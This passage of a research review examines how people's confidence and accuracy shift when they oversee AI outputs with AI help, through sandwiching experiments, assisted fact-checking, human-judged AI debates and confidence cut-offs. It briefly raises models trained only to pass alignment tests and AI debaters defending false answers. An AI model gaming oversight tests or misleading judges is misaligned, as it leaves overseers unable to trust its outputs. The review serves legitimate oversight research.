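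Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR had more access for a related assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about the speed-up. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

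Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys, and concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

Risk reviewers have almost none of the advantages of a weather forecaster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken human control or take over. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Reviewers also can't learn much from what happens next. If one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1% and another at 5%, a year without one would hardly show which of them was better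 calibrated, since they gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 95%.

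## Non-experts who judge with the help of an AI model

An organisation without suitable experts can let non-expert reviewers question an AI model. The model's help may change the reviewers' accuracy and confidence by different amounts. If their confidence rises more than their accuracy, they become more overconfident or less underconfident.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues measured both changes on two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. QuALITY, the reading task with the five-minute limit, uses stories of about 5,000 words. Five people worked on each task. They first answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a language model, then 100 different questions without it. When asked directly, the model got 57.2% of the MMLU questions and 59.2% of the QuALITY questions right.

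With each answer, participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. In each group, one person working alone scored higher (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) than the model, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them. The results therefore come from four people per task.

| Task | Help | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
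| MMLU | None | 57.2% | 54% | −3 |
| MMLU | Model | 75.4% | 80% | +5 |
| Timed QuALITY | None | 48.6% | 38% | −11 |
| Timed QuALITY | Model | 76.8% | 75% | −2 |

When people used the model, their accuracy rose by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, but their confidence rose by 26 and 37. Confidence therefore rose 8 or 9 points more than accuracy on both tasks. This did little harm on average because people had been underconfident without help. The same increase would matter more for reviewers who were already overconfident.

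The increase in overconfidence runs against the hard-easy pattern, in which overconfidence falls as questions get easier and accuracy rises. Unlike an easier question, an assistant also gives people a fluent answer to believe in.

The results without the model's help also contradict the hard-easy effect. The timed stories were harder than the exam questions, yet people were more underconfident about them. From the exam questions to the stories, confidence fell by 16 points and accuracy by only 8.6, so the slope of confidence on accuracy, b, is about 1.9.

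One possible explanation is that the time limit made the difficulty obvious. Someone who gets five minutes for a story that takes at least 15 to read knows that they have missed most of it, whereas a person who misremembers a legal rule may not notice the mistake.

This explanation is incomplete because awareness of the missing pages could make confidence fall as much as accuracy, but it does not explain why confidence fell almost twice as far. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could have noticed that they were right about half the time, yet their mean confidence was 38%. They may have underrated what they learned from skimming. When they had the model, their mean confidence was 75%, even though the time limit still applied. A visible obstacle apparently does little to lower people's confidence once they have an answer from another source.

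Chance could also explain the reversal. Even if all 400 answers per task were independent, the 7-point gap in overconfidence between the tasks would be only about twice its standard error. They were not independent, because each task had its own group of four people, who all answered the same 100 questions. A better test would give the same people similar stories with time limits of five, ten and thirty minutes.

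The underconfidence is less surprising than which task showed more of it. Pulford and Colman's students, who could also report low confidence, were underconfident at similar levels of accuracy. The line through their results predicts more underconfidence on MMLU (−6) than on QuALITY (−3).

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers by multiplying the probabilities they gave to each option. With the model's help, the groups reached the maximum combined confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. They were right on 81% of these, so they were overconfident by 18 points. On QuALITY, they reached maximum confidence on 89 of the 100 questions and were right on 88% of these, so they were overconfident by 11 points. About 16 of the groups' 22 wrong answers on MMLU had maximum confidence, as did about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY.

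Multiplying probabilities treats the four opinions as independent. If four people each give the same option 60% and divide the rest evenly among the other three options, that option's combined probability is over 99%. But all four had consulted the same model, so they could easily have picked up the same mistake.

### Answering if they know, otherwise deferring

On MMLU, people with the model's help scored 18 points higher than the model did when it answered directly, and 10 points higher than the best score Bowman and colleagues got from it by prompting. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested that people answered for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's, which would explain the gain more simply than successful oversight.

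Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model gave similar results. This pattern gives little sign that people caught the model's errors by cross-examining it. But it does not prove that their messages were useless, because they probably sent more on questions they found hard.

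A rough calculation shows that deference could account for the whole gain. Let k be the share of questions that a person knows, and m the model's accuracy on the rest. Someone who always defers on the rest has

accuracy = k + (1 − k)m.

If people without help guessed among the four options whenever they did not know the answer, their accuracy of 57.2% means k was about 43%. Setting m to 57.2%, the model's accuracy on all questions, gives a predicted accuracy of 75.6%, compared with the observed 75.4%.

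The match is this close partly by luck. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people did not know the answer to, and participants sent about five messages per question, more than they would need if they were simply deferring to the model.

The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, compared with the 76.8% observed. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy helped little there, since people had no time to read the story and so seldom knew the answer. The number of messages was also unrelated to accuracy on this task. According to Bowman and colleagues, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. This gave them a way to check the model, which may be why they were slightly underconfident on QuALITY but overconfident on MMLU, where the model was their only source.

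Selective deference helps less as models improve. If the model is equally accurate on the questions a person knows and those they don't, the advantage over accepting every answer is k(1 − m), where k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. With k at 43%, the advantage is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the advantage is zero, because the person defers on every question the model gets wrong.

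Someone who always defers to the model can also show the strong form of the hard-easy effect, like the overseer who accepts every output with the same confidence. If they know only the model's average accuracy, they have no reason to be less confident on hard questions. To match their confidence to the difficulty, they would need some sign of which questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

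People also need to recognise which questions they can answer themselves. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants with above-median initial confidence gained 6.4 points less accuracy from seeing a model's answer than the others. The difference was 9.1 points when they also saw the model's confidence. This would happen if people deferred to the model mainly when they were unsure, but the confident participants may also have had less room to improve. If people's confidence falls too slowly on hard questions, as it did in the laboratory, they will keep some wrong answers that a good model could have corrected.

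### When checking strengthens belief in a wrong answer

Before their experiment with online research, Recchia and colleagues ran one with conversations. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, again about law, medicine and Lojban. For each one, they stated a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then stated a new probability. They could not consult other sources. The model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

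Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by accepting all the model's initial answers. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

The probability that participants gave the model's answer typically rose from 53% to 81%, somewhat higher than its accuracy of 75% justified. The conversations still helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

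To find out how participants answered correctly when the model's initial answer was wrong, Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which this happened. In 20, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Participants would have fewer such clues if the model made its mistakes more consistently.

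Participants' written explanations from the later experiment suggest why online research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many of them treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One participant, whose research had not settled a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no errors in an answer is good evidence that it is right only if an error would have been easy to find. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never finds fault with a right answer. If research exposes 90% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance to 97%. If it exposes only 20%, finding nothing raises the chance to 79%. A reviewer who learned on easy material to be 97% confident after finding nothing, and who reports the same confidence on hard material, is overconfident there by 18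 points. This is the same mechanism as fixed cut-offs, applied to evidence from the reviewer's own research.

Half the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The lists did not make their answers more accurate. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that has misunderstood a question may not suggest the right things to check.

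Recchia and colleagues paid the last 39 participants an extra $15 for each right answer, but doing research still made them more confident in wrong answers.

### Kinds of help that raise reliance on errors

AI help can include a verdict, the reasoning behind it, the evidence or a statement of confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested different combinations of these. Online raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and rated the sentence. Nine groups of raters saw different versions of this output, and a tenth worked without help.

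The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It rated 60.5% of them correctly, while raters without help got 67.3% right. The table separates the sentences the fact-checker rated correctly from those it got wrong. The approximate figures were converted from the odds ratios that Jain and colleagues report.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
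| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% |
| All of these, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right less than half the time on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's overall verdict and confidence without its reasoning also lowered accuracy on these sentences, to about 53%. The verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Neither search results without selected quotations nor two opposing AI outputs shown side by side made a clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

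Search results with selected quotations were the only aid that both helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The gain nearly offset the loss, so overall accuracy did not reflect much of the harm. If the AI were right on 95% of sentences and the rates in the table stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would raise overall accuracy from 71% to 84%, even though raters would correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

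A bonus for accuracy raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But raters with a bonus still did significantly worse on these sentences when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

The effect of the AI's help also changed as raters gained experience. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, on the sentences about which the AI was least sure, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output with the AI's confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers would therefore have to test it again once those reviewers have had practice.

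Explanations looked less harmful in an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In it, 208 people considered an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use each verdict or call for more research. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. All of them could open the documents behind the verdict with one click. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the explanations did not increase reliance on wrong verdicts.

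The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants without an explanation still saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, so the experiment measured only what an explanation added. Seeing both the verdict and the certainty had increased reliance on errors in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Warren and colleagues also let participants ask for more research instead of giving a verdict. In every condition, participants named the documents as the most useful source of information, and they often used them to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

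*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports experiments with visual puzzles and with logic problems from the US law school admission test (LSAT). On the logic problems, explanations by a language model led to higher accuracy and better recovery from errors than explanations by experts or information about probabilities. One likely reason is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the problem, whereas they need outside evidence to check a factual explanation. The experiments also found that AI predictions and explanations can affect accuracy and confidence differently, so one can rise without a matching change in the other.

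An assistant can also adapt its help to how much a person trusts it. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1. When their trust was high, the assistant gave reasons against its own answer, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When their trust was low, it gave reasons for its answer, and under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. An organisation could adapt the help to difficulty instead, by showing reviewers counterarguments on the types of output they most often get wrong.

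### Experiments that varied difficulty

Most of these experiments varied the help people received rather than the difficulty of the task. Recchia and colleagues compared forms of assistance on questions of roughly the same difficulty. Warren and colleagues varied the explanations and whether the AI was right and certain, but not how hard the claims were to check. Bowman and colleagues used an easier and a harder task, but these also differed in subject, time limit and participants. So none of these experiments can give a reliable slope for people with AI help.

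*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions with AI teammates, graded the questions by difficulty. About 45% were harder for people than for the AI, and 18% were hard for both. When one AI teammate confirmed a person's wrong answer and another gave the right one, people did not switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of difficulty and also recorded confidence. More than 420 people answered questions from nine datasets, six of which appear here. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

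| Dataset | Individual accuracy without help | AI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| BIG-Bench (varied reasoning tasks) | 24.0% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.3% | 68.2% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 51.5% | 80.6% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 79.8% | 98.3% |

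Xu and colleagues showed participants an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to 191 questions about which the AI was especially unsure. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, even though they also saw an alternative to its first choice.

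These data could provide a direct test of the hard-easy effect, because people rated their confidence both with and without help. Xu and colleagues instead used the ratings to decide whether to use a person's answer or the AI's. They first rescaled the ratings to match accuracy, which removes the miscalibration that the test has to measure. The test would use the original ratings and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each dataset.

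Jain and colleagues also collected suitable data. Their raters chose one of four confidence levels, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the analysis did not use these ratings. Since some rounds covered all 1,918 sentences, a researcher could use the ratings to check whether raters were less confident about the sentences they more often got wrong, and whether seeing the AI's verdict weakened that link. The ratings cannot give a slope in percentage points because the levels are verbal.

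## Human judges of debates between AI models

In a debate, a second model raises objections to the first model's answer, which a reviewer questioning a single assistant would have to think of alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, judges of debates should pick the correct answer more often, but the judges' confidence could still be a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

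### How a debate could change confidence

A debate could reduce overconfidence by giving the judge reasons they would not have thought of. Koriat and colleagues improved people's calibration by having them write down every reason for and against each answer, and an opposing debater supplies many of those reasons. A judge who has heard a good case for the other answer also knows that the question is contested, which someone reading only one fluent answer may not realize.

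A claim also becomes more credible when an opponent had every reason to refute it and did not. Suppose a debater makes a claim that would settle the question, and the judge gives it a 50% chance of being true. The opponent never refutes a true claim and exposes a false one with probability r. If nobody refutes the claim, the chance that it is true is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Suppose half the claims in a debate are true, and opponents refute a fraction r of the false claims and none of the true ones. An unrefuted claim is then 91% likely to be true if r is 0.9, but only about 63% likely if r is 0.4. Opponents probably miss more false claims on hard questions. A judge who has learned from easy debates to be 91% confident in unrefuted claims, and stays that confident when r drops to 0.4, is overconfident by 28 points. To avoid this, the judge would have to know how good the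 debaters are at finding errors in the material being debated.

Debate could also make overconfidence worse. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot errors, and a debate gives the judge two long explanations. After reading both, a judge may feel that they understand the subject when they understand only the two arguments.

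Debate may make judges more cautious without making them more sensitive to how hard a question is. Every question gets two opposing debaters, even when the answer is obvious, so hearing an opposing case could lower confidence equally on easy and hard questions. That would reduce average overconfidence but leave the slope of confidence on accuracy, b, unchanged. The slope would rise only if judges noticed that the wrong side's case is weaker on easy questions than on hard ones.

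### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments with human judges used questions from QuALITY, the reading task Bowman and colleagues also used. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates, and neither helped people answer the questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debates continued until the judge chose to stop. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Software highlighted the quotations that matched the story word for word, so the judge knew they were genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

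| Setting | Judgments | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI model | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted final judgments into 10-point bands of confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. With so few judgments, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated judge an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08.

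The score shows how costly the judges' confident mistakes were. It is

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of rounds. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. On average, only the judges of debates between people did better than that. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty for extra rounds. But without the penalty, judges of AI debates would still have averaged only about −1, although they were right 78% of the time. Someone equally accurate who said 78% every time would have scored −0.76. A judge who gives the wrong answer 99% scores −6.6, whereas raising the probability of a right answer from 78% to 99% gains only a third of a point.

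Judges who were 90% to 100% confident were overconfident in all four settings. In debates between people, judgments with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only 4 percentage points more often than judgments overall. At lower confidence, judges were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with a person.

Some judges also ended debates too soon. In a third of the judges' mistakes in debates between people, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond.

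Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after consultancies, and 88% after debates, where they were underconfident.

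In debates where judges could not ask questions, Khan and colleagues tried keeping only judgments made with at least 75% confidence. These made up 65% of all judgments, and 94% of them were right. Since the confidence scale stopped at 95%, they cannot have been overconfident by more than one percentage point on average. If overall accuracy was 88%, the excluded judgments were right about 77% of the time, although the judges were less than 75% confident in each of them.

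In both experiments, the judge has not read the story, but the reasoning is not hard. The researchers chose questions that everyone with unlimited time to read the story had answered correctly. The judge could have answered them too with access to the text, so one well-chosen quotation may be enough. In the debates between people, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

If the debate were about a long mathematical proof with one faulty step, the debaters could quote every line accurately, and a judge who could not follow the proof would still not know whose objection was right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on some questions debaters may make arguments too complex for the judge. They hope the judge would then stay unsure rather than become confident in the wrong answer, but this is doubtful because their judges were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale.

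Judges who cannot see the story also know exactly what they are missing. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who had five minutes to read a story were similarly aware of what they had missed, and they were underconfident too. The missing text may therefore explain some of the underconfidence after debates, but it cannot explain all of it, because judges in consultancies were missing the same text and were overconfident.

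Neither study shows how the length of a debate affects people's confidence. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges. Michael and colleagues let the judges decide when to stop, so debates probably ran longer when the judge was unsure.

### Debates about scientific claims

Judges sometimes overestimate how much they know. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne viruses and bacteria than surgical masks. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after a session in which GPT-4o played either two debaters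 or one consultant.

The judges' Brier scores improved with debate and got worse with consultancy. How to interpret them depends on which version of the score the researchers used. In the version defined earlier, always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score. If Rahman and colleagues had done so, the judges' score after consultancy would be about 0.17 on the ordinary scale. That would be remarkably good for overconfident people who were right 60% of the time, so the reported scores should almost certainly be compared with 0.25.

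| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if confidence always equalled this accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

The judges initially scored slightly worse than someone who always answers 50%. They scored slightly better than that person after debate and much worse after consultancy. Even after debate, they scored worse than someone who was right equally often and always reported 70% confidence. Higher accuracy alone would also have improved their score. For someone whose confidence always equals their accuracy, the rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% would improve the score by 0.023, a little over half of the actual improvement of 0.041.

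Judges remained overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% confident. Those with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session became more confident in their wrong answers, by about 10 points with debate and 20 points with consultancy, where they heard no opponent.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a flaw. Rahman and colleagues held all the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges had also had practice. Before the debates, they were about as accurate and well calibrated as the full group had been before the consultancies, which suggests they were not noticeably better at judging claims unaided, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

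Some judges may not have treated the confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100, as a probability. Some rated their initial verdict at 40 or lower, which, taken literally, means that the other answer is more likely to be right. In the debate phase, the published rates of changed answers imply that about 57% of these verdicts were correct. Such ratings make the Brier score worse than the judges' actual beliefs would.

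In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as quantum computers or supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each participant judged only one session, so practice could not affect the comparison. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question about the same development.

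| Session | People | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence rating before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate about the question | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate about a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |

The confidence scale ran from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A rating of 68 does not mean a 68% chance of being right, so subtracting accuracy from the rating does not measure overconfidence. Changes in accuracy and mean rating are easier to interpret. With debate, accuracy rose by 16 points and the mean rating by 10. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly while the mean rating rose by 16. As in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a single persuasive model made people more confident but not more accurate.

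The judges' gain in accuracy is better evidence that debate weakened mistaken beliefs than that it led judges to the truth. They started below 50% because the researchers had written plausible false statements and about half the group held a mistaken general belief about the development. Random guessing would therefore have raised their accuracy to 50%. With only 92 judges, a rough 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 47% to 68%, which includes 50%.

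People who answered a related question ended up about as accurate as those who answered the debated question, but their mean confidence was 11 points lower. They had started 5 points lower, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest may arise because reading two detailed cases about a question gives people a feeling of understanding that makes them surer of their answer, whether or not the cases helped them.

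After the debate, judges who had started with a mistaken general belief were right 44% of the time, with a mean rating of 70, while those who had started with the correct belief were right 70% of the time, with a mean rating of 66. Misleading questions would produce this pattern, because people have little reason to doubt a false statement that fits their beliefs. But this compares two groups of fewer than 50 people rather than easy and hard questions, so it is not itself a hard-easy effect.

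High confidence ratings were still a useful sign of accuracy, although a quarter of the most confident judgments were wrong. Carro and colleagues pooled people's post-debate judgments from the debate and group-discussion conditions. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only the 27.6% of judgments rated at least 85. The judgments they dropped were right about 56% of the time.

Weighting people's verdicts by their confidence made group decisions only slightly more accurate. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 65.3%, a difference of two groups. The weighted vote was also right in two more groups when it used the verdicts people gave before the debate.

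Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the question with one another after the debate. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but the mean rating rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Arkes and colleagues had found that people were less overconfident when they expected a discussion. In this study, having the discussion seems to have made judges more confident without improving their answers.

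In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the guilty suspect. Their confidence did not track their accuracy, and those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. The researchers had altered most of the debates, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary ones. They do show that hearing both sides does not guarantee that confident judges are more often right.

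### Why the results conflict

| Study | Could judges trust quotations? | Confidence scale | Accuracy after debate | Confidence after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Probability, 5% to 95% | 88% | Too low |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Yes | Probability | 84% | Too high above 90%, too low below |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | 0 to 100 | 70% | Too high |
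| Carro and colleagues | No | 0 to 100, in words at the ends | 58% | Not comparable with accuracy |

The most important difference is probably whether judges could trust quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could defend a wrong answer by inventing a different story. In the COVID-19 debates, judges saw citations but not the sources, and the debaters could cite misinformation as well as reliable articles. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. In one of their debates, one side said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, while the other argued that the United States could not have banned something that did not functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not tell from the transcript which side was right.

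Differences in procedure may explain why the two story experiments had different results for highly confident judges. Khan and colleagues always held three rounds, whereas Michael and colleagues let judges stop when they liked. If a judge's confidence fluctuates partly at random, a judge who stops on feeling sure will tend to stop when their confidence is too high. Khan and colleagues also capped reported confidence at 95%, which left their judges less room to be overconfident. The cap is only part of the explanation, because their judges were right in 94% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence, while judges in the other study were right in only 88% of judgments made with at least 95% confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges had also had five weeks of practice and had been selected partly for how well they agreed with one another.

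Incentives seem to matter less. Michael and colleagues ranked judges by a score that rewards honest probabilities, yet their most confident judges were still overconfident. These judges may not have known which of their confident judgments were wrong.

The results also fit the hard-easy effect. Judges were underconfident where they were right 88% of the time and overconfident where they were right 70% of the time. The line for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at 78% accuracy. It predicts about 6 points of underconfidence at 88% accuracy and 5 points of overconfidence at 70%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and confidence scales.

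A comparison within one experiment would be more reliable, and Khan and colleagues collected suitable data. Several people judged each of their 47 test questions under each method, so a researcher could plot each question's mean confidence against its accuracy. The study shows how confidence and accuracy varied across questions, but only separately. With only about five judgments per question under each method, chance would flatten the slope. The researcher could reduce this problem by using half of the judges' answers to sort the questions into easy and hard sets, and the other half to measure overconfidence on each set. The result would still apply only to questions that are easy for anyone who has read the story.

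## Using confidence to decide which outputs get further checking

Checking every output twice takes a lot of work, so an organisation may accept confident verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to a second reviewer, an expert or a debate. This works best if a given level of confidence corresponds to about the same accuracy on every type of output. With a hard-easy effect, however, verdicts on hard outputs are wrong more often than equally confident verdicts on easy ones.

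### One cut-off for easy and hard outputs

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 easy outputs and 1,000 hard ones, and every verdict with at least 80% confidence stands without further checking.

| | Easy outputs | Hard outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts that stand | 900 | 700 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong verdicts that stand | 45 | 210 |
| Outputs sent on | 100 | 300 |

The reviewers noticed the difficulty, since they sent three times as many hard outputs as easy ones for further checking. Even so, 82% of the wrong verdicts that got no further check are on hard outputs. A manager who expected an 80% confidence cut-off to keep errors below 20% would find 255 errors in 1,600 verdicts, or 16%, and might see no reason to look further.

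A stricter cut-off for hard outputs would let fewer errors stand. Suppose 300 of the 700 hard verdicts have at least 95% confidence, and 45 of those 300 are wrong. A 95% cut-off would let only those 45 errors stand instead of 210, but the second reviewers would have 800 outputs to check instead of 400. If they only have time for 400, the organisation could let every easy verdict stand and use the 100 freed checks on the least confident hard verdicts that would otherwise stand. If 45 of those 100 hard verdicts are wrong, compared with 10 of the 100 doubtful easy verdicts, the second reviewers would see 35 more errors for the same number of checks.

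A confidence cut-off doesn't help if reviewers are as confident in their wrong verdicts on hard outputs as in their right ones. In that case, 30% of the unchecked verdicts on hard outputs would be wrong wherever the organisation set the cut-off.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the right cut-off can vary. A cheap AI judge called JEV gives a verdict and a probability, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, decides instead whenever that probability is below the cut-off. For each of three tests, the table shows the cut-off that kept the pair's accuracy within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's alone.

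| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cut-off needed | Sent to GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (which of two answers is better) | 92.5% | 92.5% | None | 0% |
| HaluEval (does the evidence support an answer) | 87.3% | 88.4% | 80% | 11% |
| JudgeBench (which of two difficult answers is correct) | 78.6% | 93.1% | 99% | 90% |

To set cut-offs by difficulty, an organisation has to know how hard an output is before anyone has checked it. The model's own difficulty ratings can be a poor guide. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet on average the models rated problems with the passage as easier. A process that relied on those ratings would check these answers less, although they were wrong more often. Past error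 rates for each type of task, where they exist, are probably a better basis.

### Wrong verdicts as training labels

If a developer trains a model on the verdicts that stand, the damage depends on which ones are wrong. Suppose the errors are random, so that a share e of correct outputs get the label "incorrect" and the same share of incorrect outputs get the label "correct". With a reward of 1 for each "correct" label, the average reward for a correct output exceeds that for an incorrect one by

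(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

The difference is 0.9 on the easy outputs and 0.4 on the hard ones. Training still favours correct answers on hard tasks, but less strongly, and the developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

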